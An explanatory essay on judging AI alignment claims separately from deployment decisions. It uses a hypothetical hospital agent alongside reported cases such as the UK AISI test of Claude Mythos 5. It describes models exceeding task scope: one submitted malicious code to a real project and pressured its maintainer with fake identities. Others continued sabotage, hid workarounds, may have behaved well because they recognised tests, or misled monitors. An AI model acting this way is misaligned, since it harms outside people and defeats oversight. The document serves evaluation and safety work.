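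"Best-aligned" is also a weaker claim than the one the hospital's evaluators tested. It specifies the model but not the scaffold, kind of task, maximum rate or confidence level, and the best model in a series may still not be good enough. The comparison had exceptions too. When an outside partner gave an early version of the model a research task in which the transcript already contained small acts of sabotage, it was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue the sabotage.

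Anthropic found dishonesty about workarounds, or attempts to make them harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of the model's responses. That could still mean up to 200 cases in 100 million responses, and the figure includes only what the monitoring detected.

### What the policy requires about benefits

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force when the company published the Mythos Preview documents, requires a risk report every three to six months. Each report must describe the threats the company considered, the evidence about its models' capabilities and behaviour, its safeguards and the risk that remains. A single sentence covers benefits, requiring Anthropic to explain whether it believes they justify the risks and, if so, why. The policy does not specify what evidence would be enough. Anthropic kept the same wording in a later version.

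Anthropic has to analyze benefits more fully only when it considers the industry's risk high and relies partly on marginal risk. When it releases a much more capable model between reports, it has to discuss how the model changes the risk analysis, but it doesn't have to weigh the benefits again. Anthropic could therefore follow its policy for Mythos Preview without making a new determination.

The sentence on benefits matters more than it would have under the older policy, which attached specific safeguards to fixed capability levels. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3 in February, it explained that these levels had proved more ambiguous than expected, since a model could approach a level without anyone being able to tell whether it had crossed it. The new policy relies more on overall arguments about risk, which leaves more to the company's judgment, including how much the benefits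 are worth.

### The February determination by Cizek's standard

Anthropic made its first determination under this policy in the February 2026 risk report. (Anthropic (2026) says the changes in version 3.1 were minor.) The report has about 75 pages on four kinds of catastrophic risk and about four pages on benefits. In the two-sentence determination, Anthropic says it believes that the risks are low, with a caveat about the effects of speeding up AI development, and that its work passes a "societal cost-benefit test" because the work keeps the company in a position to do good.

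The benefits are of three kinds. Anthropic can put extra effort into especially useful applications, such as the life sciences. It can develop safety practices cheap enough for other companies to adopt. It can also inform governments and the public about AI with more credibility than an organisation that has no leading models. Cizek's four sources of evidence for a use show how much of a justification this amounts to:

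| Source | What Anthropic offers | What a deployment decision would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | Examples such as more than 10,000 scientists using its research connectors in four weeks, and safety tools that others have adopted | How much of this good depends on deploying a particular model |
| Costs | An acknowledgement that its work may speed up the whole industry, an effect it calls hard to quantify | At least a rough estimate |
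| Alternatives | A comparison between staying at the frontier of AI and leaving it | A comparison with a delay, a narrower release or an older model |
| Fairness | Some evidence of who benefits, such as discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits | Whether the people exposed to the risks share in the benefits or had a say |

The evidence on risk is much stronger than the evidence on benefits. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand training transcripts for automated review, brought in outside testers and used many hundreds of hours of experts' time. It also reported embarrassing results. The February section on benefits contains no comparable search for evidence against the company's view, such as signs that few nonprofits used a discount programme.

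In its defence, Anthropic says that the risks are low at present, so the benefits need little discussion, and that it may expand the section on benefits if the risks rise. This would be reasonable for a minor hazard, which modest benefits can outweigh, but it is less convincing for catastrophes. Many people would call a 1 in 10,000 chance very low, but if the event would kill 10 million people, that chance amounts to 1,000 expected deaths. Because Anthropic attaches no number to "very low", readers can't tell how large the benefits need to be.

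A bigger weakness is that the benefits belong to the company as a whole, while each deployment decision concerns one model and one group of users. A hospital's managers could truthfully say that their hospital saves lives and needs modern software to keep doing so, but this wouldn't justify giving the coding agent direct control of the billing system. They would have to show what direct control adds over having the agent work on a copy with an engineer's review.

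Anthropic came closer to a justification of this kind in April. The system card states that the potential of Mythos Preview, "especially in defensive cybersecurity", is enough to justify the "seemingly-manageable" risks from its behaviour. This justification names a model and a use. There is also good evidence of the underlying skill, since Mythos Preview scored 83% on a test of reproducing known flaws in real software, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6. But the skill would help an attacker as much as a defender, so a high score is evidence of both the benefit and the danger. Better evidence of the benefit would be the number of flaws that partners repaired, compared with the number they would have found using Opus 4.6.

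GovAI considers risk reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. This problem may be worse for benefits, because Anthropic's policy does not include them in its list of what outside reviewers should address. The list does include whether a report contains enough information to assess the risks and how the risks could be reduced further.

### A two-part record

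Readers can apply the same separation to any published assessment. They fill in the first table once, for the claim about the model, and the second table once per deployment, writing "not stated" where the developer gives no answer. The entries here describe Mythos Preview in April 2026.

**Part 1: the claim about the model**

| Question | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| Which version did the evaluators test? | Mostly the final one; nearly all the serious incidents involved earlier versions |
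| What behaviour does the claim cover? | Attempts at six routes to serious harm; reckless shortcuts during ordinary tasks |
| How strong is the claim? | Moderate confidence that it would not attempt the serious harms; no maximum rate |
| What supports it? | Audits, monitored staff use, review of training, tests of secrecy |
| What weakens it? | Auditors missed a deliberately misaligned model; the 24-hour review missed the worst behaviour; the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of the main test transcripts; an error in about 8% of training episodes may have affected its written reasoning |
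| When would the claim need new evidence? | After further training, or when a new tool or scaffold changes how people use it |
| Verdict | Good evidence of better average behaviour than Opus 4.6; moderate evidence that it has no hidden harmful goals |

**Part 2: the deployment**

| Question | Use inside Anthropic | Release to partners |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses it, and for what? | Staff, for research, training and security | Organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity |
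| What can it do there? | Act as an agent with wide access, but not manage access permissions | Find and help repair flaws; detailed permissions not stated |
| What limits the harm? | Monitoring, code review, security controls | Selected users, restrictive terms, advice against risky uses |
| What are the main dangers? | Sabotage, or a reckless shortcut that leaves lasting damage | Misuse of its cyber skills, reckless actions on partners' systems |
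| What are the benefits? | Staff find it very valuable; no estimate | Stronger defences; evidence of skill, but no count of repairs |
| Which alternatives did Anthropic compare? | Not stated | It rejected general release; no comparison with using an older model |
| Did the people at risk have a say? | Not stated | Not stated |
| Verdict | Detailed case on risk, thin case on benefits | Plausible case that depends on keeping access narrow |

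The record doesn't produce a score, and two readers could fill it in the same way and still disagree about whether Anthropic should have gone ahead. But they would at least know whether they disagreed about the model or about the deployment. For both deployments, the empty entries are mostly under benefits, alternatives and fairness, so those are probably the best topics to ask about for a reader with one question for Anthropic.

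### Errors the case exposes

- **Reading a favourable claim as approval.** A hospital manager who sees "best-aligned model" might give Mythos Preview direct control of patients' bills. Anthropic advised its partners against uses of that kind, where mistakes are hard to reverse, in the same document that contains the praise.

- **Letting benefits make up for weak evidence about behaviour.** If a partner uses the model to repair 100 serious flaws, that is a good reason to accept a known risk. It provides no information about how often the model does something reckless. Anthropic called the risks "seemingly" manageable, and the doubt in that word should remain however large the benefits are.

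- **Using one word for both judgments.** Anthropic describes the 24-hour check as a "successful alignment review". That could mean that the reviewers found nothing alarming, or that they found everything important, and only the first was true. "Safe" is even more ambiguous. It can mean that a model rarely attempts harm, that safeguards would stop it or that somebody should release it. A reader who meets the word should replace it with whichever of these statements the evidence supports.

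- **Stretching an approval to a new use.** Anthropic warns that its assessment doesn't automatically extend to similar later models. The same caution applies when the model stays the same and its users change. In April, Anthropic set aside the risks of outside use because only a small group had access. Anthropic later extended Project Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries. The expansion may have been a good decision, but it needed its own entry in the second table, starting with who the new users were and what they would let the model do.

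## Revising each judgment after release

Three months after the hospital's coding agent starts work, 400 patients receive letters demanding money they don't owe. The managers can't tell from the letters alone which judgment to reopen, and each possible cause needs a different fix. The agent may be failing more often than the evaluators said it would, or it may have done something their claim never covered. It may also have made one of its rare, expected mistakes on a day when the engineer missed it.

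### Four things new evidence can reopen

| What needs revising | Test | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment claim, because it is false | Did the behaviour occur under the claimed conditions more often than the claim allows? | The agent takes 20 destructive actions in 10,000 ordinary tasks |
| The alignment claim, because it is badly specified | Did people rely on the claim to rule out something its wording doesn't cover? | The agent deletes nothing but sends patients false demands |
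| A safeguard | Did a check or limit perform worse than the justification assumed, while the model behaved as claimed? | The agent fails 10 times as expected, but the engineer catches 5 failures instead of 9 |
| Only the costs and benefits | Would the decision change even if the model and safeguards performed exactly as expected? | A new law makes each wrong bill ten times as expensive |

A single failure rarely refutes a claim about a rate. An agent exactly at the limit of 1 in 1,000 would average 10 destructive actions in 10,000 tasks, but would take 16 or more about 5% of the time by chance. Twelve would be unremarkable, but 20 would be good evidence against the claim, because an agent at the limit would take 20 or more only about 0.3% of the time. The count should include failures that the engineer caught, because catching them doesn't change what the agent did.

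When a claim is badly specified, the evaluators have to write a new one, perhaps a narrower one as in Guion's golf-ball case, and test it on fresh tasks.

A deployment can also become unjustified or impossible without any new evidence about the model's behaviour. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the US government imposed export controls on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic had to suspend access until the government lifted the controls, although neither model had changed.

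One incident can give the managers reason to reconsider several judgments, so they should apply all four tests even if the first gives a clear answer. They may also need to run experiments. Anthropic took about six weeks to classify a group of its own incidents, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them. In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their targets were simulated. On that reading, the main fault was the network misconfiguration.

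In September Anthropic revised its judgment after rerunning the models from points in the middle of the incidents with edited evidence. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it mistakenly believed it was in a simulation, clearer signs that the internet was real should have stopped it, but they made little difference until the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The same misconfiguration had exposed problems in both models, but better instructions could largely correct only Opus 4.7.

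### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a separate test in July 2026, asking seven models to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the permitted scope and acted against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 couldn't solve the task by permitted means and turned to a real open-source project unrelated to the test. It submitted malicious code and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

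AISI had deliberately switched on internet access to measure what a capable attacker could do, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests and actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. That percentage is a poor estimate of any general rate because some tasks were misconfigured and the runs weren't independent, since one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that the instructions for the misconfigured tasks put the network needed for the intended solution off limits, and that Mythos 5 tried to attack it anyway in 7 of 10 such runs.

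Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given that the test allowed open internet access and ran without classifiers. He has a good point about AISI's decision to run the test this way, but the set-up can't fully explain the attacks. AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without classifiers, and it acted outside the scope in only 1 of its 35 runs. Mythos 5 sometimes did so even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

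The incident therefore reopens at least two judgments. AISI's monitoring was not built to watch the test as it ran, which is a failure of safeguards. Any claim that Mythos 5 stays within its authority during difficult security work also needs revising. That claim was false if it covered tasks with no permitted solution. If it covered only the kinds of task Anthropic had tested before release, it may still be true, but it is too narrow to justify giving the model open internet access.

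### What the replays found

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes AISI's follow-up experiments. During a long task, an agent periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then let the model continue, while a simulator without internet access supplied the results of its actions.

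With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. The true rate under those conditions is therefore above about 89%, with 95% confidence. But when the researchers asked it directly, about four clarifications were enough for it to say, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person.

What a model says about an action is therefore weak evidence of what it will do. Even if the coding agent correctly answers "May you delete these records?", evaluators should still watch what it does when the disk is full.

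An explicit prohibition worked much better than the facts did. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in only 3 of 25 replays. The true rate could be from about 3% to 31%, so besides giving its agent clear prohibitions, the hospital should withhold permissions the agent doesn't need.

These replays started with the attack already under way, so they measured how reliably the model would stop. Anthropic studied how it began. According to Kumari, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models. AISI also built 100 new simulated scenarios, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task:

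| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The scenarios show that the original incident wasn't a freak event, but they don't measure how often such incidents happen in ordinary work. GPT-6 Astra's figure is especially hard to interpret because, in 89% of runs, its reasoning included a statement that the results of its actions were fabricated.

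Anthropic's newer models look much better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks improved training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test. Anthropic's explanation is supported by its finding in September that extra alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test kept out of training. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that the newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect an alignment test, a possibility that Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. The evidence that Mythos 5 misbehaves is therefore stronger than the evidence that its successors don't, so a customer shouldn't treat an upgrade as proof that the problem has gone.

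### From the test to the released models

A test without safeguards measures how often a model attempts something harmful. This provides evidence about *p*, the failure rate in the earlier formula for net benefit, but not about *c*, the share of failures that the safeguards catch. People who use a released model depend on both. For example, if a model attempted an attack in 21% of runs and a classifier stopped 95% of those attempts, an attack would still get through in about 1% of runs.

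After the July test, the deployment of Mythos 5 to partners needs a new justification much more urgently than the general release of Fable 5, which has cyber classifiers. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that Mythos 5 does not have them built in, and that Anthropic offers it only to invited partners for defensive security work. AISI is right that the public can't buy the configuration it tested, but a partner who gives Mythos 5 a difficult security task, open internet access and no live monitoring would recreate most of the test's conditions.

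The justification for deploying Fable 5 now depends more heavily on its classifiers. Anthropic found that the classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it had studied most closely. This is encouraging, but three incidents are a very small sample. A classifier that caught only 37% of such attacks would still catch all three about 5% of the time. thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, estimates that Fable 5's safeguards also interrupt roughly 5% of ordinary requests.

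Anthropic's new offline monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the worst of the company's own incidents because Mythos 5's reasoning would have led them to classify the targets as simulated. The behaviour that refuted the alignment claim would also have made a safeguard fail, so the hospital shouldn't assume that a monitor will catch a new kind of failure as often as it caught earlier kinds.

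The July test is only indirect evidence about the coding agent. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to conduct a cyberattack, and AISI's experiments covered only cybersecurity tasks. But billing work can also include tasks with no permitted solution, such as a repair that requires a password the agent doesn't have. The evaluators should include such tasks and check that the agent stops and reports the problem.

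### Anthropic's August 2026 risk rating

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14, 2026, ten days after AISI disclosed the incident. It raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and Axios reports that it cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the document, describes two other changes with different causes:

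- The rating for known chemical and biological weapons also rose, after Anthropic disclosed a gap in a classifier that it had failed to notice for eleven months. This was a failed safeguard. It meant that the earlier rating had been too favourable when Anthropic issued it, even if the models had behaved exactly as the company believed.
- The rating for automated AI research stayed at "low", but with less conviction. Models had reached the top of the company's best task-based tests, which could therefore no longer show how much more capable a new model was. The evidence had become weaker without any incident.

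The higher misalignment rating didn't lead to a general halt. Anthropic said it was not slowing development broadly, and Kumari's October article still describes Mythos 5 as available to selected cybersecurity partners. The company defends its position by saying that the risk is low even after the increase.

A decision to deploy can remain justified even when the risk is higher. Suppose the benefits of a deployment justify a catastrophic risk of up to 1 in 100,000. If the estimate rises from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 200,000, the risk is five times as high but the deployment is still justified. It would no longer be justified if the estimate rose to 1 in 50,000. Without numbers for "very low" and "low", outsiders can't tell which case the August report resembles. To defend its decision properly, Anthropic would have to state how high the risk could go before each deployment had to change.

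thezvi found some of the disclosures alarming but came away moderately reassured, provided that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". This condition is a serious weakness in the defence, because the company that benefits from the deployments also wrote the assessment. The timing raises another problem. When Anthropic issued the August rating, it still publicly described its own incidents as closer to operational failures. Its September finding of misalignment was therefore a reason to revisit the rating.

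### When to stop while investigating

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access through a containment failure. Training and evaluation relied on containment, so OpenAI had a good reason to stop before anyone knew whether the model had bad intentions.

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, after the Hugging Face breach. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company used the pause to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* contrasts this with Anthropic's statement in the same month that it did not need to slow down.

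The contrast is less sharp than it looks because OpenAI stopped training and testing, not the models its customers were already using. But OpenAI did adopt a useful default, which is to pause without first proving that the danger is real. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), staff must pause a training run or evaluation if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm.

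Whether a failed safeguard justifies a pause depends on what could go wrong while the safeguard isn't working. If the engineer's review stopped for 12 days in Deployment A, where the agent works on a copy of the billing system, the hospital might reasonably keep using the agent. At the claimed limit of 1 failure in 1,000 tasks, the agent would fail about four times in 4,000 tasks, at a cost of $800, while a pause would lose $8,000 in benefits.

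Suppose the contractor in Deployment B, where the agent edits 100 hospitals' live systems, had improved its checks to catch 96% of failures and then lost those checks for 12 days. About 400 failures at $50,000 each would cost $20 million, while a pause would lose $800,000 in benefits. The contractor should stop the agent immediately, before looking for the cause.

### Uneventful use as evidence of alignment

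If incidents can count against an alignment claim, months without one seem to count for it. They do, but how much depends on how many failures somebody would have noticed. Let *n* be the number of tasks, *p* the agent's failure rate and *d* the fraction of failures that people notice and report. The chance that a task produces a reported failure is *p × d*. Putting that in place of *p* in the calculation for clean tests gives the 95% upper bound:

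*upper bound on p ≈ 3 ÷ (n × d)*

For a million tasks without a reported failure, the bounds are:

| Share of failures noticed | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| All | 0.0003% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.003% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.03% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% |

The last bound is three times the 0.1% bound from 3,000 clean, well-observed tests. The hospital would need three million uneventful tasks to match that bound. It also needs to measure *d*, which it could do by planting failures.

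Companies can easily overestimate *d*. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. It later discovered that it had left out some transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident from January 2026 that nobody had noticed until August. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is a good sign, but a search that detects only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time.

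The formula also assumes that every failure is equally easy to notice. If staff always notice crashes but never notice concealed deletions, a year without reported failures is good evidence about crashes but no evidence about concealed deletions, however many tasks the agent completes. The problem is worse if the model behaves differently when it expects detection, because the failures that matter most are then the ones staff don't detect.

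Safeguards can also make the model's use look uneventful, so the hospital should log the deletions that a permission setting blocks and count them as failures, as in the original tests.

Published incidents don't provide a rate either. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's warning that its reports describe individual instances and shouldn't be taken to show how often misalignment occurs. A developer that searches harder will report more incidents even if its models behave better, so comparing companies by the number they disclose would penalise the most careful ones.

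### Changes that require a fresh justification

The managers shouldn't wait for an incident if the deployment itself changes. Any of these changes calls for a fresh justification, even if the model stays exactly the same:

| Change | Example | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New tools | The agent can now email patients | Whether it sends false or unauthorised messages, and how much harm they do |
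| New users | Staff at a second hospital start giving it tasks | Whether the old tests represent their requests, and whether they understand its limits |
| New permissions | It can now change the backups | The loss from a failure that staff could previously undo |
| Larger scale | Its work grows from 10,000 to 40,000 tasks a month | Whether reviewers still catch 90% of failures when review takes 667 hours a month instead of 167 |
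| Weaker safeguards | Reviewers check one change in ten | The catch rate, using planted errors |

New tools and permissions often require reassessing the alignment claim as well as the justification for deployment, because the claim was about the model in its old scaffold. A change in the scale of deployment may affect only the potential harm and the safeguards, not the alignment claim.

Gradual growth in the workload is easy to miss, but an increase of 10% a month doubles it in a little over seven months. The managers should therefore compare the current volume with the volume in their last written justification, and decide in advance what volume will trigger a review.

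They should also set a review date, because a justification can become outdated even if the set-up stays the same. UK AISI says it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models but did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced. It now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of allowing it by default.
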